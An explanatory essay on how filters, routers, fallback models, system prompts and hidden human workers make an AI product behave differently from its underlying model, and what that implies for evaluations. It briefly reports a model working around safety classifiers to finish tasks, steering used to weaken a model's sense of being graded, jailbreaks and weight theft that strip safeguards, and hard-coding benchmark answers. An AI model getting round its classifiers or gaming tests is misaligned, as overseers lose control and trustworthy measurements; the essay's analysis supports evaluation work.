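# What AI evaluations measure when products contain hidden filters, rules or people

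## What a deployed AI product contains besides its model

An AI model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as a page of text. Almost everyone uses models through products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, in which the developer has surrounded the model with other software and occasionally with human workers. The system is the model together with everything else that acts on a request before the user sees an answer. Much of the surrounding software only carries text back and forth. A patch is any rule, filtering program, hidden instruction, extra set of weights or person that changes, replaces or blocks the answer the model would ordinarily have given.

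Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents changes its weights, so the refusal stays with the model wherever it is used. A patch leaves the weights unchanged and acts only while the product serves a request. The developer can add one overnight, apply it to only some customers, and withdraw it a week later without changing the product's name. From outside, a trained refusal and a patch can look the same. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers who build on Anthropic's models, distinguishes a refusal by the model from a block by a filtering program, but the programmer sees both labeled "refusal".

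### What an evaluation score supports

An evaluation is a test with a scoring rule. Capability evaluations measure what an AI can do, such as repairing software or finding a security hole. Safety evaluations measure how it behaves, for example how often it helps with a harmful request. Validity is whether a score supports the claim someone bases on it, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test.

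Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanied their release, reports that Anthropic's new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic then rewrote the hidden instructions on its website, claude.ai, which largely fixed the problem there. A tester who examined the model alone would have correctly found a regression, and a tester who used the website afterwards would have correctly found a much smaller one. The first result supports a model-level claim, about what the model does with its patches absent or held fixed and stated, while the second supports a system-level claim, about what users of one product receive at a particular time. The website's score should not be used to reassure a hospital that builds its own chatbot on the same model, because the hospital writes its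 own instructions.

Most outside testers can examine only an app or an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. An API is closer to the model than an app is, but it is still a product with its own patches. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that current audits mostly test models in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box, and so miss what happens in between. Each company in the chain sees only the components it manages. In their example, a content-moderation service looks like a single component to an outside auditor, while its operator sees a model, several filters, a review queue and layers of customisation. Publishing a model's weights only partly helps, because the software around the model can stay closed.

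### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in about thirty words, to explain a flaw in a piece of networking software and how an attacker might exploit it. The model receives much more text than that because the product adds a system prompt before the question. This prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on tone, forbidden subjects and what to do in an emergency, and users usually do not see it. The product may also add notes from earlier conversations, search results or passages from a company's files. All of this text shapes the answer, so an evaluator who sends only the user's words through an API is testing a different system from the one the user has.

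Before the model answers, a classifier may read the request. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text into categories such as "dangerous biology" or "harmless". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on its most capable models cover everything the model reads, including web pages and stored memories, so a user can trigger one with material they never typed.

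Software called a router then decides which model gets the request. Companies route requests to reduce cost and delay as well as for safety. When the reason is safety, the router usually sends the flagged request to a different and generally weaker model, a step called a fallback. The user in the example might get a competent answer about the software flaw from last year's model and believe that this year's model wrote it, unless the product shows which model answered.

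Patches can also act inside the model as it runs. In a technique called steering, engineers add a chosen pattern of numbers to the values passing between the network's layers, which pushes the output towards or away from some behaviour. In its own tests, Anthropic used steering to weaken Mythos 5's internal representation of being graded, and found that the model then communicated differently in coding tasks. Developers can also use an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the main ones for every request or only for some. Neither technique alters the original weights, and the output text may show no sign of either.

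An output filter can check a model's answer as it is being written and stop it partway through. Anthropic has used such filters since its Claude 4 models, according to its *Handle streaming refusals*. A hard-coded rule is cruder than a classifier. It looks for a fixed string and returns a reply that a programmer wrote in advance. The user learns nothing about the model from that reply, because it would be the same whatever the model had written.

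The last possible component is a person, who may approve answers, correct them or do the whole task. For example, US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate in 2025 with presenting purchases made by workers as automated.

These parts also affect each other, which is Neumann and Singh's main concern. They imagine an employee telling a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier labels the combined text a crisis. The model then writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report, although the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. This hypothetical case shows why testing each component separately might not be enough. The model could pass any reasonable evaluation of how it responds to crises, and the product would still have this fault.

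### Silent patches and undisclosed patches

Whether a user can see a patch at work is one matter, and whether the developer has told anybody about it is another. A patch is silent if the response gives no sign that it acted, even if a document somewhere describes it. It is undisclosed if no public document describes it, even if everyone can see its effect. The combinations look like this:

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
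|---|---|---|
| Visible | Claude Fable 5 passes a flagged cybersecurity question to an older model and shows a notice (2026) | ChatGPT ends the conversation with an error when certain names come up (2023–2024) |
| Silent | Claude Fable 5, at launch, gives weakened help with building advanced AI models (June 2026) | Workers complete purchases for Nate's customers, until outsiders expose the practice |

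In the silent but disclosed case, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card but hidden its operation from users. Anthropic replaced it with a visible safeguard within days of the launch. Examples of silent, undisclosed patches are hard to find because outsiders learn of them only after somebody exposes them, so the known examples are weak evidence of how many exist.

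### ChatGPT's name filter

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed on the name David Mayer. It replied that it was unable to produce a response, showed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same failure for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Other users found more names, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

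Ars Technica attributed the failures to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. In a test by 404 Media, the error appeared even when the reporter typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. This fits a filter on the model's output, because one that only searched the user's message for "David Mayer" would have missed the reversed name. The same names caused no trouble through OpenAI's API or on its test site for developers, so the problem was in the app rather than the model. An evaluator working through the API would not have found it, but a teacher using ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a David Mayer would have.

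The filter affected more than the people it named. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could in principle keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including one of the names.

Of the filtered names, Hood's has the best-supported origin. ChatGPT had produced a false claim that Hood, an Australian mayor, was sentenced to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the wrongdoing of others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica had already seen ChatGPT fail when given his name in mid-2023 and thought the practice possibly began with the settlement. ChatGPT had also produced a false claim about Turley, describing a sexual harassment scandal and citing a newspaper article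 that did not exist. Ars Technica inferred from these cases that the other names were probably added after complaints too.

That inference is reasonable, but it does not explain every case. Turley said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. 404 Media found no obvious reason for blocking Zittrain. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet his name was not blocked, so even suing did not guarantee being blocked. The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI cites both professors' work, but the names of other writers it cites caused no errors when the reporters tried them.

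OpenAI did not answer either outlet's questions. Its only explanation, given to The Guardian after it had lifted the block on David Mayer, was that an internal tool had flagged that name by mistake. It did not identify the tool, say what the tool was supposed to look for, explain the names that remained on the list, or say why the rule applied to the app and not to the API. Neither report cites any document in which OpenAI had described the filter, so it counts as undisclosed even though anyone could trigger it.

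### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic documents the patches on its current products in much more detail. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic judged the model too useful to attackers to release to the public without them.

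The name "Mythos 5" is somewhat ambiguous, though. In the system card's evaluations, it means the model without safeguards. As a product, it went to cybersecurity partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic said at launch that it planned a separate version for biologists that would keep the cyber safeguards but drop those on biology and chemistry. The ambiguity continues in the next release: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in one passage that Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards and in another that it relaxes some of them. A Mythos score is therefore good evidence about the weights, but not necessarily about the product a given customer gets.

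Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and developing the most advanced language models, and for distillation, which means collecting one model's answers to train another. At launch, Anthropic estimated that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, and said that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. This figure is a kind of trigger rate, the share of use on which a patch acts. Trigger rates depend on who is using the product, and this one is an average over all users, many of whom want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. Anthropic tells users with routine security work to expect high fallback rates, and a benchmark of security problems would presumably trigger the classifiers even more often.

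On such a benchmark, the same weights can produce very different scores. Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, was the strongest model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated. Fable 5, the version with classifiers, made no progress on the company's offensive cyber tests when the classifiers were set to block flagged requests. When fallback was enabled, those requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about as well as that model. "Fable 5's cyber score" could refer to either of these last two results.

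In the apps, fallback is on by default. When a classifier flags a message, Claude reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, which may well trigger the classifier again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

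Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, follows the same rules, but it can divide a job among several sub-agents, copies of the model that work on separate parts. According to Bricken and colleagues, only the sub-agent that encounters a refusal switches to Opus, while the others continue with Fable 5. A finished piece of software can therefore contain the work of two models, so a tester who grades it as a whole is grading their combined work.

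The API, by contrast, provides no fallback unless the customer asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request returns a successful response whose stop reason is "refusal". If the classifier acted before the model had written anything, the response contains no text. A test script that checks only for error codes would log this as an empty answer from Fable 5 and mark it wrong. Another field normally gives the classifier's category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but when it is blank, the tester cannot tell from the record which policy was at issue.

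Customers who want a substitute answer must request it in every call. They can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose, but Anthropic does not publish its choices for each model in advance. The response records a switch in three places. The model field names the model that answered, a marker in the content shows where the output switches from one model to the other, and a usage log lists every attempt.

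Of the three, the marker is the one testers should not rely on. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API may send later requests in it directly to the substitute, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. Those turns involve no handover, so no marker appears, although the usage log still shows which model ran. In a test with many turns, one flagged message near the start could move most of the remaining conversation to Opus 4.8. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics that credit each answer to the requested model will be wrong whenever this happens.

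The way text is delivered affects what happens when a classifier interrupts an answer. Many programs display an answer word by word as the model writes it, which is called streaming. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the substitute model continues from the text already on the screen, so one answer can contain text from two models. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the substitute starts again. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues also described a case in which the block came before the first word and the retry sent no fallback event in the stream. Anthropic's current documentation describes a marker at the start of the answer in that case.

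Testing software has begun to account for this. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a tester specify fallback models when starting a run. If the tester specifies none, Inspect records a blocked request as filtered content, along with the category if there is one. A single command-line option therefore determines whether a run tests Fable 5 alone or with Opus as a fallback.

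Later releases kept these safeguards but changed what they block. Anthropic suspended both models soon after the launch. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that they returned on July 1 with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, it blocked the technique for evading safeguards that had prompted US export controls. On August 6 Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a while Claude Fable 5 behaved differently depending on where a customer had bought it.

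Fable 5.1, released on September 1, again shared its weights with its Mythos counterpart. Its classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code and raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the newest pair as sharing an underlying model too. In most of the apps, flagged cybersecurity questions to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5. API customers still have to set up their own fallback. The substitute models also have safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 sends certain cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

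Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports results from both configurations. Most rows in its table give the score with safeguards on, but the rows for cybersecurity and protein design give Mythos 5.2's score instead, and are labelled as such. Only one row, a test of scientific work by AI agents, gives both scores, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The gap is small enough to be noise, and the table does not show how often the classifiers intervened. The cybersecurity scores of 76.3% and 89.6% are accurate, but they are for a configuration the general public cannot use.

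## The case for testing the product as users receive it

A company deciding whether to buy Claude Fable 5 for security work learns little from Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity scores, because its staff will use the version with classifiers. The argument for testing whole products is that AI helps or harms people through the product they use, so tests should cover its filters and human reviewers as well as its model. If a lawyer corrects every draft that a legal chatbot writes, the client receives only the corrected drafts, and the chatbot's error rate before correction doesn't measure the quality of the client's documents.

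The same reasoning applies when a patch makes a product worse. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a drug and a filter blocks the answer. Even if the model could have given the correct dose, the nurse has to look it up elsewhere. On this view, the product should score lower, and a tester who gave credit for the blocked answer would hide a fault that the hospital could fix. Safety scores need the same penalty, because otherwise a product that refused every request would get a perfect score.

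Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed research body, supports testing the product as users receive it. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes systems as "the primary interface through which both the features and risks are experienced". In *R-BED™*, a proposed method for approving AI systems, Srivastava (2026) writes that "a deployment decision is a decision about a system, not about a model". The most developed argument comes from four computer scientists at Oxford, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Alignment here means roughly how well an AI's behaviour fits what people want from it. They accept that model tests are useful for learning about models, and object only to drawing conclusions about products from those tests alone.

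### What alignment benchmarks leave out

The Oxford argument is that a deployed product's behaviour (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the scaffolding around the model (S) and the context of use (C), or B = f(M, S, C). Scaffolding means the prompt, memory, search, tools and user interface. Context covers who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees the work. Testing the weights alone cannot determine the product's behaviour unless the scaffolding and context stay fixed or make no difference.

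Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two medical products built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The products behave differently, but no test of the shared weights could reveal the difference.

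To see how much of this existing tests cover, they audited ten well-known alignment benchmarks and an eleventh that evaluates AI graders, then added five more. Two trained coders from outside the author team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties. These included testing how a model handles vague requests, how well it keeps track of earlier turns, and whether its answers help users check them. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was high at 0.87.

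All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping users check answers. On letting users steer how the model works, τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, scored 1 and the other 15 scored 0. Four benchmarks tested interaction in some depth, but mostly different parts of it. Two benchmarks that use real users' questions also scored low overall. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, earned 4 of a possible 16 points, and Arena-Hard, which uses a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's questions, earned 1.

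The choice of properties affects these results. Three of the eight come from the same team's earlier work, and the team concedes that researchers from another tradition would have produced a different audit. The audit also covers only what benchmarks score, so it cannot show how much products differ from their models. The team ran an experiment to measure that difference.

### One instruction, three models

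Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, each received 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts. The first prompt set up a plain chatbot. The second told the model to ask for missing details before answering, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The fourth told it to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Twelve of the questions left out information needed for a good answer, and the other three were complete, as a control. Two raters scored the resulting 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt was used.

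These are the average scores, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer to an incomplete question:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for details | Propose a plan | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the fourth prompt, Claude got full marks on all twelve questions, while GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, although the differences between its results were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.063). Llama did not let the user steer its work in any of its 60 transcripts, even when the third prompt included an instruction to do so.

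Claude's result is good evidence for the Oxford view, because the behaviour changed completely while the weights stayed the same. GPT-4o's result fits that view less well, because a test with the plain prompt would have predicted this property in the other three products almost perfectly. But a tester could only learn that by trying the other prompts, and testing only the plain prompt would have failed for Claude.

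The GPT-4o result is also strange enough to need replication. The fourth prompt explicitly asked for assumptions and checks, and GPT-4o supplies them in a sample conversation that the paper labels as illustrative and separate from the experiment. Each average in the table comes from only twelve answers. The raters judged whether an answer contained aids to checking, but no real users tried to check anything. The experiment varied only the system prompt, so it directly supports the claim about hidden instructions but supports the claim about filters, fallbacks and human reviewers only by analogy.

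### Testing a customer-service agent

Singapore AISI adapted its testing method from a guide by the country's media and technology regulator. To test an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, the tester starts by asking what could go wrong in that shop, which guardrails are in place, which risks the guardrails miss and what happens if they fail. An invented refund policy or a refund to the wrong customer would matter much more here than an invented historical date.

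Next the tester reproduces the conditions of real use. The test copy needs the same filters, tools and memory of past sessions as the live product, but it must be isolated so that a test refund doesn't move real money. The test cases should resemble what customers write, including vague complaints and attempts at fraud. For a medical note-taking product, the institute recommends summaries of real consultations rather than multiple-choice questions.

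Scoring covers the agent's steps as well as its result, including whether it called the right tool and whether it issued the refund it told the customer about. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the developer has to fix and retest them. For the rest, the institute suggests comparing the agent with its previous version, with similar products or with human staff. Testing the components separately is still useful after a failure because it can show, for instance, whether a tool exposed a customer's address or an output filter failed to catch it.

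The institute says evaluators should reach the product the way its users do, "such as via API". Testing through an API suits products that people use that way, but it can mislead evaluators of a consumer app. It would have missed ChatGPT's name filter, for example.

### The fix that only claude.ai received

The Fable 5 system card's figures on the rewritten claude.ai prompt give perhaps the clearest safety example of how far a product can differ from its model. Anthropic tested long conversations in which another Claude model played a user, following a persona and tactics that the company's policy experts had written. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests through the API without a system prompt and again in the claude.ai configuration, with a nearly final version of the website's prompt. The results for Fable 5 and an older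 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their margins of error, were:

| Model and topic | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, suicide and self-harm | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Sonnet 4.6, suicide and self-harm | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Fable 5, child safety | 88% (± 5) | 96% (± 3) |
| Sonnet 4.6, child safety | 92% (± 3) | 85% (± 4) |

On both topics, someone choosing the safer model would pick Sonnet 4.6 from the API results but Fable 5 from the claude.ai results. The margins of error are wide, especially for self-harm, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but Fable 5's jump from 58% to 96% is too large to be noise.

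The system prompt probably caused most of that jump. Fable 5's classifiers target other subjects, and Mythos 5, which lacks them, scored 54% through the API, about the same as Fable 5. Short tests would have missed the problem almost entirely, because Fable 5 gave a harmless answer to single messages about suicide and self-harm more than 99% of the time even without the prompt.

Anthropic's experts had found that the model too often suggested substitutes for self-harm whose value clinicians dispute, and sometimes offered a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. The new prompt reduced both problems. It was less effective against answers that endorsed self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic says it may have to address those in training. The experts' child-safety concerns included too much usable detail in answers about the warning signs of grooming. Anthropic says the prompt largely resolved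 the child-safety problems.

Other companies' apps do not get the fix unless their developers write comparable instructions, as Anthropic encourages. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs users to a working eating disorder helpline, but without that prompt the model may still recommend one that has closed. A small company building a wellness app might not think to check whether the helpline its app recommends is still open.

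The prompt also leads the model to refuse more harmless requests. Across all the harmless but sensitive single requests that Anthropic tried, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. Refusals are still rare, and most people would accept the increase in exchange for the improvement on self-harm, but a product-level test should measure both effects.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose wording that would prevent much of the confusion. A developer would write that model M, under scaffold S and in context C, scores X on named properties, instead of writing that the model is aligned. Here, the claim would be that Fable 5, with its classifiers and the near-final claude.ai prompt of early June 2026, responded appropriately in 96% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The wording is clumsy, but a developer of a wellness app could see at once that the claim does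 not cover their product.

Their full template has six entries: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction, the scaffolding and whether it varied, the context, and the range of configurations that the evidence supports. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. They admit that a developer could write that everywhere, but the template would still show when a claim about a product rests only on tests of the model.

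Scaffolding can raise a model's score as well as lower it, so the model's score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the product's. Fable 5 did much better on claude.ai than without a prompt, and in their own experiment Claude rose from 0.42 to 2.00. The template comes with a rule that evidence from a lower level, such as a model test, gives an upper bound for claims about the deployed product. That rule seems wrong, at least if it refers to scores.

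### When a product score expires

Anthropic calls its Fable 5 safety results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. This is a serious practical objection to product testing. An evaluator may spend two months studying a chatbot and publish the results a week after the company rewrites the system prompt. The weights of a named model normally stay the same, so a model test at least describes something that still exists.

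Defenders of product testing can answer that a product's score goes out of date because what users receive has changed. If Anthropic deleted the self-harm instructions from claude.ai, the model's score without a prompt would still be 58%, even though the website's users would be worse off.

Testers can also limit how much evidence each change invalidates. Srivastava proposes attaching every test result to an exact configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Suppose a refund agent runs behind a separate program that rejects any payment over a set limit, whatever the model writes. If the company replaces the model, the evidence about the payment limit can remain valid, but the company needs to test again how the agent answers customers. Srivastava says nobody has yet validated the proposal empirically. It also requires testers to know when something has changed,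 and outsiders often lack that information, although a company's own testers usually have it.

Outsiders can rerun a small set of tests at regular intervals, much as Singapore AISI recommends for monitoring after release. Companies already track measures such as clicks, delays and how many users return in their live products. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these measures show whether a product meets the company's goals, and that a user who trusts a wrong answer may well come back the next day.

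Products are harder to compare. Two hospitals' chatbots may have different prompts, search tools and patients, so the difference between their scores could have many causes. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards. The Oxford paper suggests running every model under the same few scaffolds, which would make results comparable but somewhat less realistic, because few companies would sell exactly those configurations.

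### Patching to the test

A developer can also patch a product to pass a particular test. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 of the 500 questions on a public benchmark, or 60%. The developer adds a rule that looks for the exact text of 100 questions the model got wrong and returns the right answers from a list. The product now scores 80%, but users gain nothing unless they type one of those 100 questions word for word. Someone who counts every filter and rule as part of the product seems to have no grounds for objecting to the score, since the product did return 400 correct answers.

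Computer hardware testing is a similar case. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes programs that measure how fast computers run. The tester supplies both the machine and the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor, so a SPEC score has always measured the two together. SPEC (2020) requires any method of improving performance on its CPU 2017 tests to help "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites".

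In February 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had broken this principle. The compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one test program, which converts documents between formats, with a technique of little use elsewhere. SPEC added a note to every affected result it had published. ServeTheHome reported the ruling in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* and soon raised its count to over 2,500. Most of the affected results were for one generation of Intel's server chips.

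The Tom's Hardware headline *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* is a little too strong. SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference and said it would not publish new ones that used the optimisation.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares one of the affected servers with a later one that had faster chips and a compiler without the optimisation. The later server scored higher on nine of the ten tests and much lower on the tenth, the one in SPEC's ruling. The servers differed in other ways too, so this is only a rough check. ServeTheHome estimated that the optimisation raised the overall score by a single-digit percentage. This is plausible because SPEC combines the ten results as a geometric mean, so doubling one result multiplies the overall score by the tenth root of two, an increase of about 7%.

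Intel's compiler ran the whole program and produced the correct output instead of returning stored answers, only faster than it would have run a similar program that its makers had not studied. SPEC admits that a general improvement is sometimes hard to distinguish from a trick for one test, but its rule is still a good reply to the objection about hard-coded answers. People use a benchmark as a sample of a much larger set of tasks, and a patch that works only on the sample makes it unrepresentative. In the imaginary example, the 80% score is accurate for the 500 answers but is a bad estimate of how the product will do on other people's questions. Testing the bare model would not remove the problem, because a developer can train a model on the test questions.

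A tester can expose the trick by rewording the known questions or changing their numbers, which defeats a rule that looks for exact text. A more sophisticated patch might recognise a paraphrase, so the tester also writes new questions that need the same skills. In the example, the product's score would fall from 80% to about 60% on the new set. With 500 questions in each set, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points.

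The new questions might simply be harder, so the tester should also give both sets to several other products. If this product's score falls much further than theirs, the old score was too high, but the tester still can't tell whether the cause was a hard-coded rule or a model that memorised the questions in training.

SPEC had advantages that most AI evaluators lack, because its rules require testers to disclose the compiler and settings and to use components that others can obtain. Even so, the note appeared only after Intel had released a compiler without the optimisation. Tests become less useful over time in any case, and SPEC retired CPU 2017 on November 17, 2026, after releasing a successor.

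The same check is worth running on claude.ai's 96%. Anthropic's experts found faults in the model's conversations and rewrote the prompt to correct them, and the scores with and without the prompt come from the same evaluation. The new instructions address general habits, such as offering a diagnosis, so they should also help real users and would probably satisfy SPEC's rule. The simulated user also improvises its lines, which leaves little for a fixed rule to match. But the experts may have unintentionally fitted the prompt to these particular personas. New personas written by people who had not seen the prompt would give a better idea of how the website responds to someone in distress.

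## The case for testing the model without its patches

Anyone who relies on a test of the finished product assumes that its patches will keep working. That is reasonable when a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot about a drug dose, because the nurse has no reason to tamper with the chatbot. But someone who wants its help breaking into the hospital's network will look for a way around the patches. If the hospital has only a score earned with every patch working, it learns little about what that person could do once one fails. People who test for dangerous abilities therefore try to measure the model without its patches.

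### How patches come off

A jailbreak is an input that gets a product to do what its safeguards should block. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It considered the jailbreak minor because the demonstration had found only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But it also said it suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not currently possible.

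A developer can also remove a patch on purpose. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders in late June while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5, which had fewer patches, was the only version Anthropic had permission to bring back until the dispute ended, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

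Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Even when a company runs classifiers on its internal work, the model may get around them. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 doing things such as working around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

Someone who steals the model's weights doesn't get the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. If a state succeeded, Fable 5's scores wouldn't show what that state could do.

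### Three versions of one model

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so switching off the classifiers does not always show what a model can do. On a test of skill, a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions about growing a virus and answers the other 20 correctly, it scores 20%, even if it could have answered all 100. For this reason, developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse.

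In one example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused to run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one by itself, so removing the refusals would not have made Opus 5 dangerous in this way. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better, scoring in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its human targets were simulated.

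For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the version to suit the question:

| What Anthropic tested | Version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials and automated tests on known biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier, helpful-only version | Refusals could hide ability |
| Harmless stand-ins for designing new biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 | The tasks did not provoke refusals |
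| Cybersecurity skills | Mythos 5 | It shows the underlying ability, and cyber partners use this version |
| Alignment, and safety when using tools | Mostly Mythos 5 | Classifiers would obscure the model's own behaviour |
| Harmful requests and users in distress | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | People meet Claude in different products |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | The test is of the safeguards themselves |

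The most worrying result on new biological weapons came from one of the harmless stand-ins. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

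Six pairs is a small sample, and designing a defence is different from building a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. As a result, it added new biology classifiers to Fable 5. Testing Fable 5 with those classifiers already on could not have shown whether the model needed them.

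The same reasoning can justify weaker patches. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model is much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, so its safeguards are similar to the lighter ones on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### One set of weights, two cyber results

These are the cyber scores for Mythos 5, with safeguards off, and for Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
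|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw and could use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is widest on the Firefox test, where the model had to build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to gain some control over the victim's software. It is narrow on CyberGym, where the model only had to reproduce a flaw. The Firefox test left out several of the browser's usual defences, so the 88.4% figure is not the chance of breaking into somebody's computer.

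Anthropic can say both that these weights have the strongest cyber skills it has ever evaluated and that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. Both statements can be true. Someone who heard only the first might think the public release reckless, while someone who heard only the second might see no need to guard the weights closely. The first matters more to the people who protect Anthropic's servers, and the second to those deciding whether to release Fable 5.

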